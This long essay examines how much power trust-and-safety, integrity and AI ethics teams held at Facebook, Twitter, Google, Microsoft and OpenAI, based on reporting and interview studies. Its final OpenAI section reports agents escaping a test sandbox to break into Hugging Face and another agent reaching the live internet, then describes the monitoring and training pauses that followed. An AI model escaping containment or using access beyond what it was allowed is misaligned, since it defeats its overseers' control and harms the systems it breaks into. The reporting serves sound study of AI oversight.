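The team wrote that the stronger version's results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions" and tried something else, apparently without an executive having to reject it. Like staff officers who recommend only what line officers will accept, these engineers had learned what would be approved. A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company never made a News Feed decision solely because of its effect on time spent.

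Sometimes a safety change did not reduce user activity as feared. From 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. When the company later cut the angry face's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation and graphic violence, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The Washington Post reported that users were as active as before.

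The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people used "Love" 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry", so anger influenced the News Feed much less than the headlines implied. This is true of anger's total influence, but a rare reaction can still matter if people use it mostly on certain kinds of post, and the fall in misinformation suggests that they did.

Integrity staff also had tools that didn't work in practice. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, but Nieman Lab notes that a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of someone's feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

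### Idealists and pragmatists

Besides the push for growth, integrity teams had to contend with Facebook's public policy staff, who dealt with governments. According to an internal Facebook memo, the policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to ranking and looked at how the changes would affect politicians. Roose and colleagues report that policy executives vetoed a tool called "correct the record", which would have told users when they had interacted with false news, because it would mostly have notified people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Facebook also had a detector for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract hateful comments, but limited it to groups for similar reasons.

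Rosen denied that politics had decided either case. He said the notifications had worked less well than hoped, and that the detector could penalize publishers for their followers' comments or let someone hurt a page by flooding it with abuse. These are serious objections, and an integrity team would have been wrong to ignore them.

Staff did not always believe such explanations. BuzzFeed News, in *Joel Kaplan's Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban*, quoted a departing researcher who said that well-supported proposals had been "prematurely stifled or severely constrained", often for fear of how outsiders would react. Roose and colleagues describe a company divided between "idealists", who wanted to do more about harmful content, and "pragmatists", who feared for growth or expected a political backlash. An engineer with good test results could see a political objection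 as cowardice, while the policy executive who raised it could see the engineer as a zealot.

### Civic Integrity breaks up

In the days after the November 2020 election, false claims of fraud spread quickly on Facebook. Zuckerberg agreed to an emergency change that gave more weight to the quality of news publishers. Some employees wanted to keep the calmer News Feed that resulted, but Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent.

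Facebook had reasons to remove its emergency measures, which it compared in its 2021 memo to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. For example, it had limited live videos that its systems flagged as possibly related to the election, including some that had nothing to do with it. The company kept some measures until February 2021 and made at least one permanent.

In December 2020 Facebook dispersed Civic Integrity. Its staff joined teams in Central Integrity, a larger organisation under Rosen, and colleagues expected Chakrabarti to look for another role, according to The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked with the unit, later said Facebook had concluded that, with the election over, it no longer needed the team. Rosen replied that Facebook had merged the team into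 a bigger one rather than disbanding it, so that methods developed for elections could help with problems such as health misinformation.

Rosen's explanation is plausible, since false posts about vaccines and about voting spread through the same ranking system. But a unit with its own head can take a disagreement to the chief executive, which is harder for 300 people in other teams with different managers and goals. In 2022 the New York Times, quoted by Election Law Blog, reported that Facebook's core election team had once included more than 300 people and met regularly with Zuckerberg. By then, about 60 people worked mainly on elections, and they met with another executive. At least for election work, Facebook seems to have diluted the team's efforts more than it integrated them.

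Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, gave a similar reason for splitting up its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. It preferred teams for specific issues, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*. OpenAI later distributed its preparedness work in much the same way.

### Two warnings in one day

Haugen gave thousands of pages of internal documents to journalists and regulators. On 5 October 2021 she told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook regularly put profits ahead of users' safety, as Fortune (2021) reported. Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision meeting with its top executives. That limits what she could know first-hand, but the documents' value as evidence doesn't depend on her seniority. Stepanov, for example, wrote about a meeting where she had presented the proposal herself.

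The same day, Arturo Béjar e-mailed a warning of his own to Zuckerberg and other executives. Béjar had led Facebook's work on protecting users until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant at Instagram. An internal survey had found that 13% of Instagram users under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Béjar told another Senate subcommittee about the e-mail in November 2023.

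Facebook relied heavily on a different measure called prevalence, the share of all content views that went to posts breaking its rules. For hate speech it was about 0.05%. Béjar wanted the company to set goals based on what users said had happened to them. Both measures can be accurate and still differ greatly. If hate speech were spread evenly, a person who saw 200 posts a day would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one hateful post in a week. Prevalence also excluded much of what distressed the teenagers, because it broke no rule.

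Béjar said that Zuckerberg never answered, and that other executives were sympathetic but did not make the changes he asked for. If so, this is a clear case of placation. Meta said it used both kinds of measurement and had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their parents. Those tools are evidence that Meta worked on teenagers' safety, but not that Béjar's warning changed anything.

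### Meta changes its rules, and a court changes its product

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using professional fact-checkers in the US, loosen its rules on hateful speech, and no longer search automatically for minor violations. He accepted that Meta would catch less harmful content, but said it had been removing too many innocent posts. The company estimated that one or two in every ten of its enforcement actions had been mistakes, which at millions of removals a day meant hundreds of thousands of wrongly removed posts. Meta later reported that mistakes in the US had fallen by about half in early 2025, while bullying and violent content had risen slightly.

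Over-enforcement was a failure of the safety system, and fixing it was a legitimate aim. Politics probably mattered too. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that Donald Trump had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg. Many employees felt blindsided, according to reporting cited in The Bulwark's *Zuckerberg vs. Democracy*.

American states sued Meta over harm to children. In New Mexico, a jury found thousands of violations in March 2026 and set a $375 million penalty, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta disagreed with the verdict.

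A larger trial began in Oakland on 18 August. The states alleged that Meta had designed features to drive compulsive use by children and misled the public about the risks. On 26 August the two sides announced a proposed settlement, described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The judge approved it the same day, according to PPC Land (2026), which examined the court papers. Meta denied liability. The trial ended before Zuckerberg could testify, so the court never ruled on what executives had done with their staff's warnings.

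Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.2 billion if Snap, TikTok and YouTube come under similar obligations. The guaranteed instalments are about $1.17 billion a year, and Meta earned that much from advertising in less than two days in the second quarter of 2026. The changes to the product may matter more. Unless a parent agrees otherwise, teenagers will be limited to two hours a day on Meta's platforms, with exceptions such as messaging, and will have no access to most features between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta will also hide like counts from them. An executive who would accept no material loss of engagement would have been hard to persuade to limit teenagers' time.

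An independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information and can take concerns directly to the states. Meta must also interrupt teenagers' long sessions with pauses. It can decide whether to redesign the pauses, but the court will presume compliance only if Meta has assessed how they perform and either improved them or recorded why it did not. This gives Meta a legal incentive to consider changes before rejecting them.

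Some of the changes may do little good. According to the Wall Street Journal's reporting on Haugen's documents, Facebook's experiment with hiding likes found no change in users' overall wellbeing. Executives still argued for letting users hide likes, partly because offering the option would look good.

### Two weeks at Twitter

Twitter's trust and safety staff lost their influence much faster. Elon Musk took over the company on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about half its employees on 4 November. Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, said his department had lost only about 15% of its staff. He resigned on 10 November.

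Roth's team had already correctly warned Musk about his plan to sell the blue check mark, which until then had shown that Twitter had verified an account's identity. According to press accounts, the staff gave him a seven-page list of risks, including that impostors would buy the check mark. Twitter began selling the new check marks on 9 November and suspended sales two days later, after impostors posed as public figures and companies, including the drug maker Eli Lilly.

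In a New York Times essay that month, Roth wrote that Musk intended to make the final policy decisions himself. He argued that a company whose owner sets rules by decree has little need for people whose job is to develop rules based on principles.

Musk thought that the old team had enforced a left-wing political creed, and he gave journalists internal documents to support this. Pirate Wires argues more broadly that platforms first censored fringe ideas and then mainstream conservatives. The best example is Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block a New York Post story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate. Roth later agreed that blocking the story was a mistake.

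Twitter suspended more conservatives than liberals, but a politically neutral rule against misinformation could have produced that gap. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts from October 2020. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the quality. The study can't show that Twitter's staff applied their rules neutrally.

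An insider's account in the Columbia Journalism Review also describes staff who hesitated. When Trump told the far-right Proud Boys to "stand back and stand by" in September 2020, everyone on the team thought he had gone too far but struggled to say definitively what he meant.

Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that Twitter, now called X, had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% since Elon Musk's takeover and had cut the number of engineers working on trust and safety from 279 to 55.

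| Fact to record | Facebook's Civic Integrity, 2020 | Twitter's trust and safety team, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| To whom the team reported | Chakrabarti; from December, managers in a larger unit under Rosen | Roth, and through him Musk |
| What it could stop | It could propose and test changes to ranking, but senior executives had the final say | Posts that broke the rules, which Musk could rewrite |
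| Who controlled its resources | Facebook's executives | Musk |
| How colleagues described it | Reporters placed those who wanted stricter measures among the "idealists" | Musk considered it politically biased |
| What happened to one specific warning | Zuckerberg would not extend the reshare fix, proposed by integrity staff, if it materially reduced MSI | Musk sold the check marks anyway, and impostors bought them |

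### A profession that argues for its budget

The field's professional association estimates that more than 100,000 people worldwide work in trust and safety, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025). For *The end of trust and safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues interviewed people in the field about its prospects. They reported layoffs, reorganisations and narrower duties, which they attributed largely to political pressure and changes in what executives wanted.

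*A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025) quotes several of its twenty interviewees. One thought companies were testing "how little moderation they can do". Another said the work "is not a cost center. It is a profit enabler", and a third pointed out that Coca-Cola would not want its advertisement next to a white supremacist's post. The interviewees were worried about their jobs, so they are not a neutral sample, but their account of the layoffs agrees with the public record.

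Their argument for the work relies on what Suchman calls pragmatic legitimacy, and X gives it only mixed support. Jackson reports that X lost users, advertisers and revenue after the cuts, but that some advertisers later seemed to be returning and its valuation was improving. Meta's share price reached a record after it relaxed its rules in 2025. Share prices depend on much else, including hopes for AI, but an executive could not have cited Meta's as proof that trust and safety pays.

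Some teams can now justify their work by saying that the law requires it. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) describes a shift from human rights towards compliance. Growth teams will find it harder to argue with a legal duty than with an appeal to conscience. But Jackson relays a warning that companies will concentrate on the problems they can measure and neglect harder ones. This danger would be greater for AI ethics staff, who often have no agreed measure of harm.

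## AI ethics teams in large technology companies

When an AI ethics worker recommended a fairness toolkit, software that shows how well a model works for different groups of people, engineers asked him what score they had to reach: "Is it 80%? 85%?" He often could not tell them, because neither the law nor researchers had settled how fair a model has to be. Facebook's integrity staff could at least show an executive how much less misinformation users had seen.

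Sanna Ali of Stanford University heard this story while interviewing 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, which she wrote with two Stanford colleagues and a Google researcher. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), 21 of them worked or had worked on responsible AI. The other four worked in machine learning without that focus. The interviewees' employers had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff. Ali and her colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. It is hard to say which way the sample leans, because people with a grievance may have been keener to talk and people with a lot to lose may have kept quiet.

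Ali calls the ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to sell their services to one product team after another. Colleagues were mostly friendly and said they were happy to help, but the staff seldom had the authority to require a review or the money to fix the problems it found. Ali's team also asked ten product managers at large firms about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one had heard of a team working on it at their own company.

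### Launches, targets and reorganisations

Ali and her colleagues found three barriers to this work, one of which was that companies prioritized product launches. An interviewee called Sam (all interviewees' names are pseudonyms) said product teams liked her suggestions but then told her they had no time for them before launch. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when collecting better data would have meant starting again. Gabriel, an interviewee with a background in philosophy, thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if ethics staff joined projects early, but he wondered why teams kept coming to them so late.

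Ethics staff also struggled to quantify harm. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

James also had three bosses in three months, because the company kept reorganising its teams. Nobody could tell him what his team had already tried. Frequent reorganisation lets a software company move people to the projects that need them, but it is especially hard on staff who rely on personal relationships. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, used to ask around about whose opinion mattered in a product team before presenting his results there. After a reorganisation, he would have had to find that out again.

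A director called Siva had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that a small team could not keep auditing every product, which is a fair objection to central review. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed", although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

### Who takes the risk

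In a firm with a compulsory review, the reviewer raises problems because the procedure requires it. Most of Ali's interviewees had no such procedure, so anyone who objected to a launch did so as an individual, usually to more senior people whose promotions depended on launching. Dave left one company after realising he would be the one to spot a serious problem just before or after a launch, and might have to become a whistleblower with "no protections in place".

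The risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a black woman with experience at several technology companies, said that the people most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves. She said she felt she had to speak up when she saw something terrible. Some of the replies reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, but she had to answer diplomatically because she needed her colleagues' cooperation. The experiments by Wellman and colleagues also suggest that people without authority face worse consequences for objecting.

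Ali's study did not follow careers, so it cannot show how often people suffered for objecting. But many interviewees gave the same example, Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team, which other researchers admired for its criticism of mainstream AI. In 2020 they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper was about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Google's search engine used one called BERT. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks in the draft.

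- Training the models takes so much electricity and money that rich organisations benefit most, while climate change hurts poor communities most.
- The training text is too large for anyone to check, so models can learn abusive language from it and neglect people who write little online.
- Companies put researchers and money into models that manipulate language without understanding it, at the expense of other approaches.
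- The models write well enough to deceive people.

The third argument has aged badly, since large language models became much more capable than it implied. The others are still live concerns.

Google told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, each described the dispute in an e-mail to colleagues. Platformer published both e-mails in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

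Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared this one a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers later decided that it was not good enough because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru then demanded to know whom the managers had consulted and exactly what those people had said. According to Dean, she wrote that she would leave if she was not told, and Google accepted her resignation.

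Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Her manager's manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it within days. At first nobody would tell her what was wrong with it. Later her manager was allowed to read her the criticisms from a confidential document, without saying who had made them. She sent a detailed reply and received another order to retract the paper.

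She also denied having resigned, saying that she had asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday and that Google cut off her e-mail before she returned. By then she had told an internal mailing list for women and their allies to stop writing documents about diversity, because "it doesn't make a difference". Google reportedly considered that message inappropriate for a manager to send.

Dean's procedural complaint is reasonable if Google normally enforced its rule. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Authors can also add missing references in an afternoon. Bender said she was willing to add them, and the draft already mentioned some of the research on efficiency and bias.

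Dean had a stronger point about the environmental figures. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that he later said it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better statistics. He was probably referring to the draft's estimate that one unusually energy-intensive training method would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Gebru replied that many respected institutions had cited the same work. Even if Dean was right, a paper with a wrong figure usually just needs a correction.

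Gebru could not find out who objected to the paper or what change would have satisfied them, so this was not a considered refusal. Google did not have to accept her conditions for staying, but it could have answered her questions about the paper before she set any. The dispute is also limited evidence about product safety, because Google suppressed a publication, and none of these accounts describes the team asking to change or delay a product.

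### Mitchell's dismissal and Google's changes

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell's account. According to Fortune (2021), Google said its systems had detected that someone had used an account to copy thousands of files and share them with outsiders. A source quoted in Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) said Mitchell had been using automated scripts to search her messages for signs that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google fired her on 19 February for breaking its code of conduct and security policies. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes Google's statement that she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

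Many employers would fire a manager for sending confidential files outside the company, whatever her motive. If Google's description is accurate, she trusted its internal channels so little that she broke its rules to collect evidence she did not expect its own inquiry to find or publish. Google finished that inquiry on the day it fired her and did not release the findings.

After Gebru's exit, Google tied the pay of vice presidents partly to diversity goals, promised a simpler process for approving research, and introduced procedures for sensitive departures. Dean apologised for not handling her exit with more sensitivity. Google also put ten teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a respected engineer who reported to Dean. Megan Kacholia, the manager who had dismissed Gebru, no longer oversaw them, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2021). VentureBeat reported that several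 members of the Ethical AI team learned of the reorganisation from the press.

Croak said debate about AI ethics had become polarising and that she wanted people to talk "in a more diplomatic way". She may have been right about the tone of the debate, but the researchers' main complaint was that their managers had refused to discuss a paper.

The review process also troubled researchers outside the Ethical AI team. In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, who had co-written a paper on extracting training data from language models, told hundreds of colleagues that Google's lawyers had made "deeply insidious" edits, BusinessLIVE reports. The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Google denied trying to control the tone and said its lawyers had corrected legal terms, which could explain why they removed "breach" but hardly explains why they replaced "concerns".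 Dean admitted that Google's special review for sensitive topics "is and was confusing". A manager promised a new questionnaire by mid-year and said most papers would need no extra checks.

| Fact to record | Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–21 |
|---|---|
| To whom the team reported | Kacholia and, above her, Dean; from February 2021, Croak, who also reported to Dean |
| What it could stop | No product, as far as these accounts show; its managers could stop its papers |
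| Who controlled its resources | Google's research managers |
| How colleagues described it | Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru; Croak called debate in the field polarising |
| What happened to one specific warning | Google ordered the authors to retract the paper or remove its employees' names; a version appeared online without Google's name |

### A new measure on the dashboard

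In most firms, ethics staff spend more time on tools and reviews than on papers. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked whether that work changes products. They interviewed 26 people in the US who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, half of them in social media and half at firms that sell to businesses.

Their main distinction is between institutionalising a practice, or making it a standard part of how the company works, and changing a product. Suppose an ethics team persuades its company to add a fairness measure to every A/B test. A product manager tests a new way of recommending videos and finds that people watch 2% more, but that recommendations get worse for Spanish speakers. She sees both results and launches anyway. The practice is fully institutionalised, but it hasn't changed the product. An interviewee whose team had added such a measure said that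 getting it included was one thing and "having people take action on it is another".

The ethics teams had improved their companies' practices. Some companies required product teams to document a model's risks and pass a review before release. Others built fairness measures into software that every engineer used, so ethics staff did not have to visit each team. The required reviews gave ethics staff more power to negotiate, but not the final decision. One applied scientist, at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, remembered being told that the team had three months before launch and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

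Ethics teams often had no agreed terms for working with product groups. One interviewee's team had engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. Another interviewee said that each project began at a different stage, with different resources and access to information. The product teams that took part were often already interested in ethics and may have needed the help least. In one case, the ethics staff could not access the system that users would see, so they wrote their own programs to collect its output.

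Three ways of presenting a concern did change products.

- Regulation: interviewees said that a concern became hard to ignore once a lawyer said the law required action. One thought this would override "any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".
- Product quality: ethics staff described a harm as a fault that would drive customers away. A toxic or inaccurate chatbot, for example, is also hard to sell.
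- Crisis: during elections, public unrest or bad publicity, product teams let ethics staff make bigger changes. One engineer built a tool to recognise sensitive content in such a period, and it led to a broader permanent project.

These arguments win what Suchman calls pragmatic legitimacy, but they fail when a harm is legal, unprofitable to fix and not in the news. One product manager said that if fairness conflicted strongly with a product's goals and there was no near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". Another interviewee wanted to improve local civic content, but the product team thought it was too small a part of the platform to affect the team's targets.

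The arguments can also lead to the wrong fix. A company can block its chatbot from mentioning gay people, which prevents insults and bad headlines but leaves gay users with a chatbot that won't discuss their lives. Ahlawat and colleagues call the overall result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version a company can release.

Several interviewees thought it right that product managers made the final decision. One said their job was to explain the ethical measurements, and that a model also had to be useful and affordable. Some disputes ended in compromise. In one, an ethics team wanted to restrict several sensitive uses of a generative AI product, and the product team accepted some of the restrictions but kept the feature it most wanted to sell.

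Ahlawat and her colleagues interviewed no product managers outside ethics work, and many of the ethics staff admitted they knew little about how product teams made decisions.

### Microsoft closes a team

Some of the people Ahlawat and her colleagues interviewed had lost their jobs in layoffs. In March 2023, while adding OpenAI's models to its products, Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had helped product groups apply the company's AI principles. Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere.

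Microsoft replied that the work continued in other units. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said more people there and in product teams were now responsible for applying its principles. That is plausible, and staff inside a product team hear about the team's plans earlier. But someone still has to turn general rules into changes to particular designs, and the staff Microsoft moved into product teams now had to persuade their own managers.

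### After the arrival of generative AI

Both interview studies predate today's AI systems. Ali's appeared in June 2023, and Ahlawat's interviews ended that July. Some interviewees already worked on generative models, but none could describe teams whose products write most of a company's code or act for hours without supervision.

The broadest update is Deng and colleagues' review of studies published up to August 2025. From 2023 onwards, more companies had specialist jobs for this work. Some included good documentation in employees' performance targets, whereas earlier studies usually found that people did it on their own initiative. But teams were still short of staff, and companies preferred to assign engineers to building models. Generative AI also made testing harder, because a model that writes text has far more possible outputs than one that approves or rejects loans. Five of the review's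 nine authors work for Microsoft, which gives them an interest in the subject, though their findings about companies' priorities are unflattering.

Resistance from technical staff may be a bigger problem for AI ethics teams than inadequate tools. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve the checklists, templates and audits at a technology organisation. Based on observations of 11 meetings and four working sessions, it concluded that the more pressing problem was that technical staff felt little connection to the process and resisted it. The fieldwork dates from 2023, covered one organisation at an early stage, and included only five formal interviews.

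*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations and finds much the same gap as the earlier studies did. All four had governance frameworks and public commitments to responsible AI, and none openly dismissed its principles. But when competition was intense, the people responsible for ethics had little authority to change strategic decisions.

Red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it could do, is now a common form of safety work on generative AI. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did such work or were close to it. Eleven said it began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the testers should let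 the defending team win, to avoid trouble later. Another had broken into an AI weather forecasting system and paused its sensors. Managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop, although the defenders could not repair the flaw.

More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had less than a year's experience, and several worked at universities, so they may not represent Chinese companies, let alone American ones. One of them, an engineer at an online shopping company, said that regulators were unlikely to single out his company because violations were common, and that the safest company would give its customers a worse product. He said his company would therefore avoid being the least compliant in the industry and "aim to be the second least".

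## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Most of the ethics staff in those studies had to ask for resources one project at a time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team, Superalignment, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, led the team with Jan Leike, who had spent years researching the problem. Unlike Yahoo's Paranoids, the team had a promised budget and a leader on the board, but it lasted only ten months.

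### A fifth of the computing power

The promise was smaller than it sounded. OpenAI offered the team 20% of the computing power it had secured when it made the promise, spread over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, the team would get 20, or an average of five a year. By the fourth year, a fast-growing company might be using 400 units, and the team's five would be about 1% of that.

The team apparently never received even this much computing power. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike and Sutskever left that month. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and said it would spread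 the work through the rest of its research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

Sutskever's conflict with Altman may also have caused the team's troubles. In November 2023 Sutskever had voted with other directors to dismiss Altman, who returned within a week, and Sutskever lost his board seat. A team whose leader had tried to remove the chief executive might have struggled for resources whatever it was studying, which makes its troubles weaker evidence of OpenAI's view of safety research. But they do show that a team can't rely on a promised computing budget if someone else allocates the chips. Superalignment had no stop authority, and managers could hold up its work without disputing any of its findings.

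In October 2024 OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, which advised it on whether the company and the rest of the world could cope with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left to publish with fewer restrictions and to be independent of the industry, and OpenAI moved the other members to different teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, they closed the team even though they agreed with its main conclusion. But Brundage did not accuse them of ignoring him, and a company can reasonably close an advisory team when its head leaves.

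### A rule for dangerous models

Superalignment did research and AGI Readiness gave advice, but the Preparedness team worked under a rule that could delay a model. OpenAI introduced the rule in December 2023. The first version set up the team and a Safety Advisory Group, and limited the development and release of models based on their risk, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, divides the decision as follows.

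1. OpenAI tests a model for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack.
2. If the model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must reduce the risk sufficiently before release. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards.
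4. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's leadership had the final word and could reject objections from the Preparedness team or the advisory group. In the Navy's submarine programme, by contrast, the safety office can halt certification until the others resolve its objection. Still, OpenAI had published the thresholds before anyone knew which model would reach them, which gave the framework some of the advantages of Google's error budget, although people, rather than a monitoring system, have to judge whether a model has reached "Critical".

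The framework affected launches. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and added safeguards before release, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This was a burden, but a much smaller one than stopping work on a model would be.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness, a role within its larger Safety Systems organisation. Seven months later the company reorganised both preparedness and Safety Systems.

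### A merger and a disputed closure

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

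OpenAI was already dealing with a serious failure in which its AI agents had escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company began treating this as a security incident on 5 July and disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns about OpenAI's corporate structure, reports that around 700 agents took part. It isn't clear whether Chen knew about the break-in when he wrote the memo, and companies usually plan this kind of merger for more than a few days, so the timing alone is poor evidence that either event led to the other.

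The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

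Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Nobody seems to have lost a job. A biologist who works with other biologists may design better tests than one in a general risk team, and Jain could still compare the results. Constantin argues that no single team now understood all the risks. That would matter most for a model that is worrying in several areas but alarming in none. Facebook had made a similar change when it dispersed its Civic Integrity team.

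On 6 August, about a week after the reported split, OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Dividing the team had evidently not stopped the company from finding a serious danger or acting on it, though staff may have designed the tests before the change.

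### Two pauses in training

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as its framework required, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security standards. On 18 August the company announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

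OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring systems used about 20% as much computing power as the models they monitored used to produce their output. Experts quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing power used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million.

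OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research into its new, more secure computing environments before other work. Leike's team had complained in 2024 of getting too little computing power, and now safety and alignment research got priority access to a scarce resource. Monitoring is also harder to underfund than a research team, because a company that requires monitoring for every training run has to pay for it each time it starts one.

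On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" threshold. Later that month Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaved as intended, before more employees could use it. Lehane also promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough.

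The next pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent in training reached the live internet, which OpenAI had believed impossible. The agent's behaviour contradicted an assumption in OpenAI's safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it stopped that training run and later extended the pause to its most capable models' training, evaluation and use of tools. The pause ended on 1 October.

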